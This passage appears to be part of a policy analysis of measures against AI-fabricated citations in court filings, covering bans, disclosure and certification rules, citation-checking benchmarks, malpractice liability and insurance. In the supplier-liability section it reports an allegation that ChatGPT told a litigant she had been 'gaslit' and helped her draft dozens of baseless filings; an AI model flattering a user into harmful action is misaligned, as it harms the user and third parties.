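Bell applied the ban to both open and closed AI systems, despite objections from law firms that had paid for closed systems, which keep client data private. Mondaq (2024) criticised the first version for drawing an unclear line between permitted and restricted software. The court replaced that version before it took effect. The current version exempts spelling and grammar correction, transcription, translation, search engines that only list websites, and legal software that uses AI to search.

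That line now divides features within ordinary products. Google often puts an AI-written answer above its list of websites, and the note classes CoCounsel as generative AI although it comes from the same company as Westlaw's search. A word processor's suggestion may correct a witness's grammar or rephrase the witness's evidence, and a solicitor can legally accept only the first kind.

In November 2025, Bell invited lawyers to comment on the note as part of a review (*Statement regarding use of Gen AI*, 2025). Meanwhile, the Local Court of New South Wales adopted it from January 2026 (*Practice Note*, 2025), and the Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026) still listed it in May. The neighbouring state of Victoria has set limits without a general ban, according to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia's Supreme Court of Victoria*. Nobody seems to have compared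 the accuracy of filings in the two states.

### Can a judge enforce a ban?

A few American judges have gone further than New South Wales. Michael Newman, a federal judge in Ohio, barred lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI to prepare any filing, with penalties up to dismissal of the case. Christopher Boyko, another federal judge there, adopted a similar ban. Newman exempted legal search engines such as Westlaw and Lexis, and general ones such as Google. All three now use AI to write answers, so a lawyer could obey the order and still copy an invented quotation from an exempt tool.

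If everyone obeyed a ban on AI drafting, nobody would file AI errors. A ban is also simple to understand, and people who have never heard of hallucinations can learn from it that something is wrong with the tool. Someone who lacks the skill or the legal database to check an answer may be better off without AI.

A judge can spot a fake case in a brief but cannot see whether a lawyer used AI to write it. The Stanford study of complaints found that software for detecting AI text is unreliable on legal writing. A judge will therefore usually learn of a breach of an AI ban because a citation turns out to be fake. The judge could have penalised the fake citation without a ban, so the ban makes the penalty heavier but not more likely.

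People who obey a ban on AI are mostly those who would have checked its output anyway, and they lose a useful tool. Others use AI secretly, so they can't ask a colleague to review its work. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit case, the firm's own ban did not keep fabricated citations out of its briefs.

### Declaring AI use in Canada

A disclosure rule lets people use AI as long as they say so. Since December 2023 the Federal Court of Canada has required a declaration in any document that is prepared for a lawsuit and contains AI-generated content. Sookman's *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI* quotes the wording as "Artificial intelligence (AI) was used to generate content in this document". Law360's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure, won’t use automated decision-making tools* explains that the rule excludes software that only follows pre-set instructions,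 such as voice recognition.

Chief Justice Paul Crampton says the rule lets the other side read each citation with more care, instead of assuming that a lawyer's cases exist (National Magazine's *If you’re going to be using AI, we want to know*). The declaration is therefore meant to raise the detection rate for fake citations.

Canada's Federal Court describes compliance with its AI disclosure rule as almost non-existent, according to Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*. Crampton told Schmitz that when speakers at conferences ask who uses AI, more than half the room raise their hands. Some of them may use it only for work that the rule does not cover, but that can't explain so large a gap between use and disclosure.

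Incentives better explain why lawyers don't declare AI use. A declaration encourages the opponent to search the document for mistakes, which is riskiest for lawyers who haven't checked their work. In May 2024 the court promised not to draw negative inferences from a declaration, but it could not promise that opponents wouldn't, and the rule is meant to make opponents suspicious. A lawyer who stays silent risks little unless a citation proves false. Even then, the lawyer in *Hussein* paid only C$100.

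Sookman argues that a declaration of AI use is unnecessary if a person has properly verified the content. Readers don't know whether anyone has, but a declaration doesn't show that either. It also becomes less informative as AI use spreads, because if most filings carried one, an opponent would be no closer to knowing which to check.

Disclosure makes more sense for expert witnesses, because nobody can look up how an expert formed an opinion. In November 2026 a British judge told experts to be open about their use of AI, in line with a recommendation by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales (So, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*, 2026). Some courts are still adopting broader disclosure rules. After the *Payne* murder case in Georgia, judges in Cherokee County, near Atlanta, began to require a disclaimer on filings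 made with AI (WSB-TV, *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court*, 2026).

### Certificates that someone has checked

A certificate is a signed statement that a person has checked the filing, whether or not the statement mentions AI. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed an early version. Filers would have certified either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed all generated text for accuracy, including citations and legal analysis (Texas Lawbook).

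Critics called the proposal largely redundant, because existing rules already make lawyers answer for what they sign. They also feared "satellite litigation", meaning side disputes over whether a certificate was true. The court considered the rule in 2024 and rejected it, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. But the Eastern District of Texas, a federal trial court in the same region, moved in October 2025 to require lawyers to verify computer-generated content, as self-represented litigants there already had to.

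Several American courts changed their rules in 2026, and they did not all ask for the same thing.

| Court | Status | What the filer vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | In force since June 2026 | The authorities exist and the filing cites them accurately |
| Texas | Proposed in June 2026 | The signer has verified the filing, and its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |
| Pennsylvania | Proposed in October 2026 | The filer has thoroughly reviewed any AI content, including summaries of the law |
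| Tenth Circuit | Starts in January 2027 | A human has verified every cited authority and quotation |

The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) adds no new rule and advises lawyers on best practice under the existing ones. The Florida Supreme Court (2026) requires everyone who signs a court filing to vouch for its citations, whether or not they used AI. This rule replaced a patchwork of local orders that had required disclosures or certificates about AI (Jones Day, *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification*, 2026). It avoids the two weaknesses of the Canadian declaration, because nobody has to admit to using AI or decide what counts as AI.

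The columnist in NY Daily Record (2026) wrote that putting such a basic duty into a rule "borders on absurd". *A Positive Step* (Langham, 2026) makes a more substantial criticism. Florida's certificate covers only whether an authority exists, so a lawyer can sign it honestly and still misstate what a case decided. The state's conduct rules don't close this gap, because they forbid only knowing misstatements.

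The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) is meant to cover part of that gap by including holdings, the points of law that a case decided. Under a note, the rule does not apply to disagreements about how to interpret a case. The proposal would also require judges to impose a milder sanction, or explain why one would not be enough, before holding a signer in contempt, striking a filing or dismissing a case.

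A much stricter local order on the Texas courts' website requires filers who used AI to name the programs and swear, under penalty of perjury, that the document contains no misstatements of law. Most careful lawyers would hesitate to swear to that, since opposing lawyers often disagree about the law. The requirement could discourage honest filers from using AI without stopping reckless ones, who may sign the certificate without reading it.

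The Tenth Circuit is the first federal appeals court to adopt such a rule. Possible consequences of a breach include waiver of the affected issue, striking the document, dismissal of the appeal and payment of some of the opponent's fees (Henderson, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, 2026). Under a rule proposed in Pennsylvania, penalties would range from a reprimand to dismissal (Altoona Mirror, *State may require court filers to verify AI citations*, 2026).

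The law professor Raymond Brescia argues that advance rules like these complement sanctions rather than replace them. There are two good reasons to agree. A certificate requirement warns people before they file, including those who don't know that AI can invent cases, whereas a sanction comes afterwards. It also makes a later sanction easier to justify. A lawyer who has signed a statement that a human checked every quotation will struggle to claim that a fake one was an innocent oversight, which matters most where judges must find bad faith before imposing a sanction. The Alberta judges in *Reddy* relied on the court's earlier notice about AI in much the same way.

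The main doubt about certification rules is whether people read what they sign. The lawyers in *Mata* had already certified under Rule 11 that they had made a reasonable inquiry. A certification that names a specific task, such as opening each cited case, might work better than a general promise, but no study appears to have tested this on court filings.

### What citation-checking software does

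Software can check a citation in four steps, each harder than the last:

1. It looks up the reference, for example volume 217, page 309 of a series of law reports, and sees whether any case is there.
2. It compares the name of that case with the name in the brief.
3. It searches the opinion for any words that the brief puts in quotation marks.
4. It judges whether the opinion, at the cited page, supports the claim.

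The first three steps mostly involve matching, and the fourth needs a language model or a person. Verma gives an example from a real filing of a citation that passes the first two steps and fails the third. The brief cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* by its correct name and number, but the sentence it quoted, about a lawyer's duty to supervise, does not appear in the opinion.

Each step of an automatic check also needs the correct text of the court decisions. The United States has no complete free collection of them. CourtListener, the best-known free collection, has gaps and often lacks the official page numbers. Fake cases can also appear in real opinions, because judges quote them when they sanction lawyers. Westlaw and Lexis now attach warnings to those opinions and remove links from the fake citations. UNC Law Library counted 889 such opinions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw in June 2026.

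### How accurate the software is

The most relevant test is the 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written case descriptions, which they checked by hand. The set contains 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them wrong. They ran the systems below on 390 of the 1,300 items.

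| System | Share of errors it found | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search tools | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) with search tools | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 with search tools found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented authorities, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, largely because it had no access to the official pages. All but the weakest of the models found more than 80% of the non-existent cases. The system also found more than ten typing errors that lawyers had left in the original briefs. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate current performance, although access to opinions remains a limit.

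More than half of GPT-5's flags were wrong, and the proportion would probably be higher in real briefs, because most contain far fewer errors than the test did. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which raised the fewest false alarms in Verma's study, wrongly flagged 5.4% of the valid citations in legal briefs. It caught 97.2% of the citations to an unrelated case and 54.0% of those to the wrong page.

Suppose a firm runs this model on 100 briefs with 20 citations each, and 1% of the citations are wrong. The model would flag about 107 of the 1,980 good citations and between 11 and 19 of the 20 bad ones. At least five in six flags would be false alarms, so they would be nearly worthless as evidence against a lawyer. They would still be valuable to the lawyers who wrote the briefs, because reading about 120 cited passages takes far less time than reading 2,000. Lawyers who read only the flagged passages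 would miss between one and nine errors, so the software is better at shortening the check than at replacing it.

Some of the false alarms may be debatable, because three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

Combining models halved the number of wrong citations in Demir's test. Demir accepted the best chatbot-style model's answer only if a "decision model" agreed, and a person had to review the rest. Decision models return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, and cost a few cents per thousand questions. The most cautious decision model still picked a wrong holding in 30% of the cases where none was right, and rejected 26% of the correct holdings.

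### Screening at the courthouse

A court could run software on every filing as it arrives to check for fabricated citations. Princeton CITP proposes this and points to a related project in Los Angeles County, where the court and Stanford researchers have introduced AI tools that look for defects in default judgments. No court appears to have reported screening all its filings this way.

The main advantage of screening is that it works even if the opponent doesn't check the citations. It would find nearly every non-existent case, so even a modest penalty would be enough to make lawyers look cases up. It could also prevent the harm altogether if the court sent the filer the list of unmatched citations before anyone else read the document.

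Automatic citation checks risk accusing honest people. The benchmark's test set included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A court that automatically rejected unmatched citations would therefore punish filers for citing obscure decisions. A fairer response would be to ask the filer for a copy of the case, which an honest filer could provide but someone who relied on a hallucination could not.

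Courts can get much of this benefit without software. In *Reddy*, following Alberta's rule to provide a link to or copy of each authority would have exposed the fakes. The rule is fair in Canada because CanLII, a free public database, covers courts across the country. A Canadian tribunal has described checking a case as "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases in the United States can charge up to $100 per query, so the same rule there would be hard on self-represented litigants unless the court also gave them free access.

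### Comparison with penalties

| Measure | How a breach comes to light | Cost to honest users | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Usually through an error or an admission | They lose the tool | None on errors |
| Disclosure | Usually through an error or an admission | Extra suspicion from opponents | Very few people comply in Canada's Federal Court |
| Certificate | Usually through an error | Small, if they already check | None on errors |
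| Automatic check | Software looks at every citation | Time spent on false alarms | Accuracy tests, but no trial in a court |
| Penalty | An opponent or judge notices the error | Little, unless they make a mistake | Lawyers' own accounts of Rule 11; unclear for AI |

Bans, disclosure rules and certificates share the main weakness of penalties, which is that a breach usually stays hidden until someone finds a bad citation. Of these measures, only automatic checks directly raise the detection rate. But they work best on fabricated citations, and the brief in *Farris* cited only real cases. To find out whether a brief misrepresents a real case, a person still has to read the opinion, and the threat of a penalty may make a busy lawyer do it.

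The rule changes of 2026 make it possible to measure effects that people have so far had to guess at. The Tenth Circuit's certificate starts on a known date, so researchers could compare briefs from before and after January 2027. They could make the same kind of comparison for Oregon's list of fines. If a few courts introduced screening at different times, a similar comparison would show whether lawyers start to check more or rely on the software to find their mistakes.

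## Does liability for damage work better?

A client who loses money because a professional did not check AI output can sue for negligence. Damages go to the person who suffered the loss and can equal the whole value of a lost case, far more than a typical fine of a few thousand dollars. In theory, this should give professionals a stronger reason to check, but few clients can prove negligence, and when they do, an insurer usually pays most of the damages.

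### What a client must prove

The client has to prove that the professional owed them a duty of reasonable care and breached it by doing worse than a reasonably careful colleague would have, that the breach caused the client a loss, and that the court can measure the loss.

A client can easily establish that a lawyer owed them a duty of care, but a lawyer normally owes none to the other side. Avianca could not have sued Mata's lawyers in negligence for the hours its own lawyers spent looking for fake cases, so opponents depend on cost orders. Breach is also fairly easy to prove when the lawyer has cited a case that does not exist. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reasonable lawyer must now expect AI to fabricate, so relying on unverified authorities is evidence of breach if it harms the client. Breach is harder to prove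 when the lawyer has misrepresented a real case, because careful lawyers can read the same decision differently.

Most claims would probably fail on causation. The client has to show that the result would have been better if the lawyer had checked, which means arguing the original lawsuit again within the negligence claim. American lawyers call this the "case within a case". Roberto Mata would have struggled to prove causation. The court that fined his lawyers dismissed his claim the same day because it was filed too late, and real citations would probably not have saved it. The asylum seekers in *Lnu* won their appeal despite the fake cases in their brief, so they had no loss that a court could measure.

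Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney's AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Michigan Court of Appeals refused a new trial to a patient who was suing a hospital, and decided to sanction the patient's lawyer for citing hallucinated precedent. To win a negligence claim against the lawyer, the patient would have to prove that a properly researched appeal would have won a new trial, and that the new trial would have gone better than the first.

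Suppose a court throws out a claim worth $200,000 because of fake citations, and the claim had a 40% chance of success. In most American states the client recovers nothing from the lawyer, because the client would more likely than not have lost anyway. English courts can compensate the client for the lost chance, here worth about $80,000, and have done so for lost lawsuits since *Kitchen v Royal Air Force Association* (1958). The liability risk for the same carelessness therefore differs greatly between the two countries, especially for lawyers with weak cases, who are the most tempted to ask a chatbot for helpful authorities.

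In Australia, many clients could not sue, because advocates are immune from negligence claims over their work in court and over work outside court that closely affects how a case is run. This immunity probably covers most fake citations in written submissions. England abolished the same immunity in 2000.

### Claims so far

Insurers have started to see claims over AI errors, but little information about them is public. Every year EPIC, an insurance broker, surveys companies that insure American law firms. In 2026, seven of the 13 insurers reported an increase in AI-related claims (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). In earlier years, insurers had worried about AI but reported no claims.

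The survey does not report the number of AI-related claims or name a lawsuit or an outcome. Snape also cites an industry report in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI at work rose from 31% to 69% in a year, so claims could have risen without anyone becoming more careless.

No published judgment yet appears to award a client damages for a professional's failure to check AI output. The $625,000 malpractice judgment against Arleesha Wilson in Ohio was for neglecting a roofing dispute, not for citing fake cases, and Deloitte gave the Australian government a refund without being sued. The client in *Flycatcher* may have the strongest claim, because it lost by default after its lawyer kept filing fabricated citations. The lawyer's conduct caused that loss, but the client would still have to show that it had a good defence.

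The insurers in the survey also see only part of the profession. Bolivar reports in *AI claims reach legal malpractice market* that together they cover more than 80% of the 200 highest-earning American firms, whereas Pfefferkorn found AI errors mostly in small practices.

Clients sue lawyers mostly over work that no judge reads. Sullivan (2026) reports in *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks* that the insurers surveyed had 15 claims of $100 million or more, only one of which appears to have involved litigation. Trusts and estates produced the most frequent claims. Liability therefore covers work that court sanctions miss, such as contracts, wills and private advice. But an error in a will may go unnoticed until the client dies, so a lawyer who skips a check today has little reason to worry about being sued.

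### How insurance changes the incentive

Professional indemnity insurance, which Americans call malpractice or errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, pays for a professional's legal defence and for damages above a deductible. It protects clients, because many solo lawyers could not pay a large award themselves. It also weakens the professional's incentive to check AI output, because the insurer bears most of the loss.

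Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, models this problem for professionals whose value lies in catching AI errors. The professional keeps a share r of any loss and passes the rest to an insurer, which adds a markup m to its premiums. An audit reveals how good the professional is at catching errors with probability q, and the insurer then sets the premium to match. Without that information, careful and careless professionals pay the same premium. The share of a loss that rewards the professional for being careful is

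r + (1 + m) × (1 − r) × q

If the professional keeps 10% of the loss and the insurer never audits, that share is 10%. With a markup of 20% and audits that succeed half the time, it rises to 64%. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile once the loss exceeded about $9,150. If the whole loss consists of insured damages, the threshold rises to $91,500 without audits, but only to about $14,300 with the markup and audits. This stretches the model a little, because Bauer studies the decision to maintain the skill of catching errors, not the decision to check one brief.

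Bauer also finds that a promise to pay damages can help clients recognise a careful firm, because a firm that catches its errors expects to pay less often. But if the insurer doesn't audit, the firm's own capital limits the range of jobs over which one such promise separates careful firms from careless ones, and buying more cover does not widen it. In the paper's illustrative scenario, where the insurer sets premiums for the profession as a whole, careful firms keep 49% of the gain from proving their skill when the insurer does no audits and 97% when it audits fully. These results are theoretical, but they are a clear reason to look at what insurers ask before they sell a policy.

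### What insurers ask

British insurers have begun to ask law firms about AI, though not in much depth. Marc Rowson of the broker Lockton told the Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, that the insurers who ask want a summary of AI use rather than "forensic questioning". In another Law Gazette article, he says insurers care about the accuracy of the work, data security and precautions, including where a human verifies the output.

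Today's Conveyancer's *AI is now a question on your PII proposal form* adds that underwriters ask how firms use AI in each practice area, what policies govern it and whether staff have had training. Many firms now complete a full form only about every three years and a short declaration in between. A firm can answer all these questions well without opening any of the cases it cites, and the firm in *Lnu* could have done so. In Bauer's model, insurers that rely on such answers have a q close to zero.

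American insurers seem to be moving in the same direction. According to Snape, many already ask extra questions about AI and want evidence that firms are managing the risk. A useful audit would look up the citations in a random sample of a firm's filings, and software can cheaply detect fabricated ones. No insurer appears to have announced that it does this.

### The 2026 exclusions

Some American insurers have chosen to exclude AI from coverage instead of monitoring it. In January 2026, three generative AI exclusions written by ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, became available for commercial general liability policies, the kind most businesses buy. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them and a broader exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley.

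| Exclusion | Type of policy | Losses it excludes when they arise from AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' liability, E&O and fiduciary liability | Any use or development of AI, including failure to spot AI content from someone else |

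Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use the ISO forms or their own versions. By mid-year, a review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many policies contain it.

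The ISO forms hardly affect a lawyer who cites a fake case, because the client's loss is financial and general liability policies don't normally cover professional mistakes. Exclusions like Berkley's matter much more. Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reported in May 2026 that brokers had seen sweeping AI exclusions on some policies for lawyers, architects and medical facilities. The exclusions were not yet widespread, and most professional policies did not mention AI. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) was reporting that exclusions were spreading through professional policies too, and that most policyholders had not checked their cover.

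An exclusion puts the whole loss back on the lawyer, which should encourage a lawyer with savings to check. A lawyer with few assets has less to fear from a large claim, and their client may recover nothing. Berkley's wording also excludes both a lawyer who checked every citation but missed one subtle error and one who checked nothing. It therefore discourages AI use more than it discourages carelessness, and gives lawyers a reason to hide AI use from their insurer.

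English rules avoid part of this problem. Solicitors' firms must buy insurance that meets their regulator's minimum terms, which do not let insurers exclude AI errors. The insurer has to pay the client even if the firm misdescribed its practices, but can sometimes recover the money from the people responsible. Most American states don't require lawyers to have malpractice insurance.

### What medicine shows

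The best evidence on whether liability makes professionals more careful comes from studies of doctors. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), a review in the medical journal JAMA, covers 37 studies from 1990 to 2019. Most of them compared places or periods in which doctors faced different risks of being sued, measured for example by insurance premiums or state laws that limit damages.

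| Outcome | Studies | Found no link with liability risk | Found limited evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth care, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside childbirth care | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures of safety and quality | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The review concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. However, *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that patient safety in hospitals gradually worsened in five states after they limited damages. These studies mostly compare more liability with less, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if patients could not sue at all.

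Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, came closer to that comparison by studying the American military health system. Active-duty soldiers could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their family members could. Both groups could sue over treatment in civilian hospitals. When the military closed a hospital on a base, many patients had to move to civilian ones, which gave soldiers the right to sue. Family members already had that right, so the change in their care shows the effect of moving hospitals, and any extra change among soldiers can be attributed to the right to sue.

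Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that military hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatient care for patients who could not sue, and those patients did no worse on any outcome the study could measure. The extra spending on patients who could sue looks like defensive medicine, meaning tests and treatment that protect the doctor more than they help the patient. So doctors respond to the threat of a lawsuit, but the response may not make patients safer. Patients who could sue had to sue the government, not the doctor, so the result is also relevant to professionals whose employer would pay.

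Liability might work better for citations than for medicine, because a lawyer knows exactly how to avoid citing a fake case, while a doctor often can't tell which extra test a court would expect. Checking citations defensively also takes little effort, though lawyers could respond in more wasteful ways, such as refusing to use AI or padding a file with memos to prove their diligence.

Other features of medical liability would probably carry over to law. Few victims sue. Localio and colleagues (1991) compared New York hospital records with malpractice claims and found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. Claims are also slow and expensive. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) reviewed 1,452 American malpractice claims and found that they closed an average of five years after the injury. For every dollar that patients received, another 54 cents went on lawyers,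 experts and other costs.

### Should the AI supplier pay?

A client or a professional might try to recover the loss from the company that made the AI tool. Insurance Insider US reports, citing the AI insurance firm Testudo, that nobody names the suppliers of legal AI as defendants in negligence cases where a law firm relied on their output. The suppliers pass the liability to the firm, which is supposed to review the output before anyone else sees it. Restrepo and colleagues think that claims over defective design or inadequate warnings could become viable, since a New York court has allowed such claims to proceed against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, over its algorithms. But they note that courts have no settled doctrine for legal research tools.

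*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a case in the federal court in Chicago, also tests supplier liability, but here the user's opponent is suing. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life, and her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. According to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), Nippon alleges that ChatGPT agreed she had been "gaslit". She then fired her lawyers and used the chatbot to write more than 60 filings, including one with a fabricated citation. Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping her to abuse the legal process and practising law without a licence.

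OpenAI replies that ChatGPT predicts text and cannot have the knowledge or intent that these claims require. Nippon answers that it is suing OpenAI, which is responsible for its product and trained it to behave as it does. The case was still pending in October 2026.

Supplier liability could make the most difference when litigants represent themselves, because other penalties barely affect them and they usually have no insurance. An opponent who has to answer dozens of their baseless filings may be unable to recover the cost from anyone but the supplier.

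European law offers little help to a client who loses a case because of a fake citation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier in some cases for victims to prove that someone's fault caused an AI system to do harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal was not meant to cover harm from a human decision when the AI only gave information or advice, so it would probably not have applied to lawyers who rely on a chatbot. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, compensate people for injury, property damage and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as a failed lawsuit.

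If suppliers had to pay, professionals might check less. If a lawyer could recover 60% of any loss from the supplier, the loss that makes checking worthwhile in the earlier example would rise from $9,150 to about $22,900. Courts can limit this effect by reducing the award to a lawyer who failed to check, as they do in ordinary negligence claims when the claimant was also careless. A lawyer can't pass a reprimand or a suspension on to a supplier, so those penalties would still encourage checking.

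Supplier liability could reduce errors in a way that penalties on lawyers can't, because a supplier can build in one automatic lookup that stops its tool from presenting non-existent cases to thousands of lawyers, who would otherwise each have to check every brief. Lawyers are better placed to check whether a real case supports their argument. It would therefore make sense to hold suppliers responsible for invented cases when they advertise a tool as reliable for legal research, and to leave lawyers responsible for misrepresented authority. The risk is that suppliers respond with more disclaimers, which the studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review suggest do little. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts a more useful response, in which companies compete by guaranteeing AI output and accepting liability for it.

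### Liability and soft sanctions compared

| | Negligence claim | Soft procedural sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often years | Weeks or months in court, usually 6 to 18 months with a regulator |
| What starts it | The client learns of the error and sues | An opponent or judge notices the error |
| What someone must prove | Breach, causation and loss | The false citation and, for some powers, bad faith or serious carelessness |
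| Amount | Up to the value of the lost case | A median of $3,000 when American lawyers pay anything |
| Who pays | Mostly the insurer | Usually the lawyer or firm |
| Who receives the money | The client | The court or the opponent |

Sanctions may deter lawyers more than liability does, even if liability costs more per error, because insurance can cover most of a malpractice claim. Suppose one in every 100 errors that come to light leads to a successful claim for $200,000, so that liability costs an average of $2,000 per error. Sanctions cost less. Vaquill found that 27% of the American lawyers in Charlotin's database had to pay something, which comes to roughly $810 per lawyer if the $3,000 median is used as an average. But a lawyer whose insurance has a $10,000 deductible would pay an average of only $100 per error towards liability claims, plus any rise in premiums. American malpractice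 policies commonly exclude fines and sanctions, so the lawyer pays those in full.

Liability works better where no opponent checks the work, as with a contract or a private memo, and when the loss is large enough to justify a lawsuit. A sanction is the only realistic penalty when the client was not harmed or would have lost anyway, as in most of the well-known cases. It is also the only penalty for wasting the time of opponents and judges.

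Sanctions and liability can reinforce each other. The judges in *Miller* and *Johnson* made lawyers send the sanctions order to their clients, which alerts clients who might have a claim. The order can also help a client prove that the lawyer was careless, although the client still has to prove causation. If an insurer raised the premium after such an order, even a reprimand would be expensive, and the insurer could learn of the order without auditing the firm.
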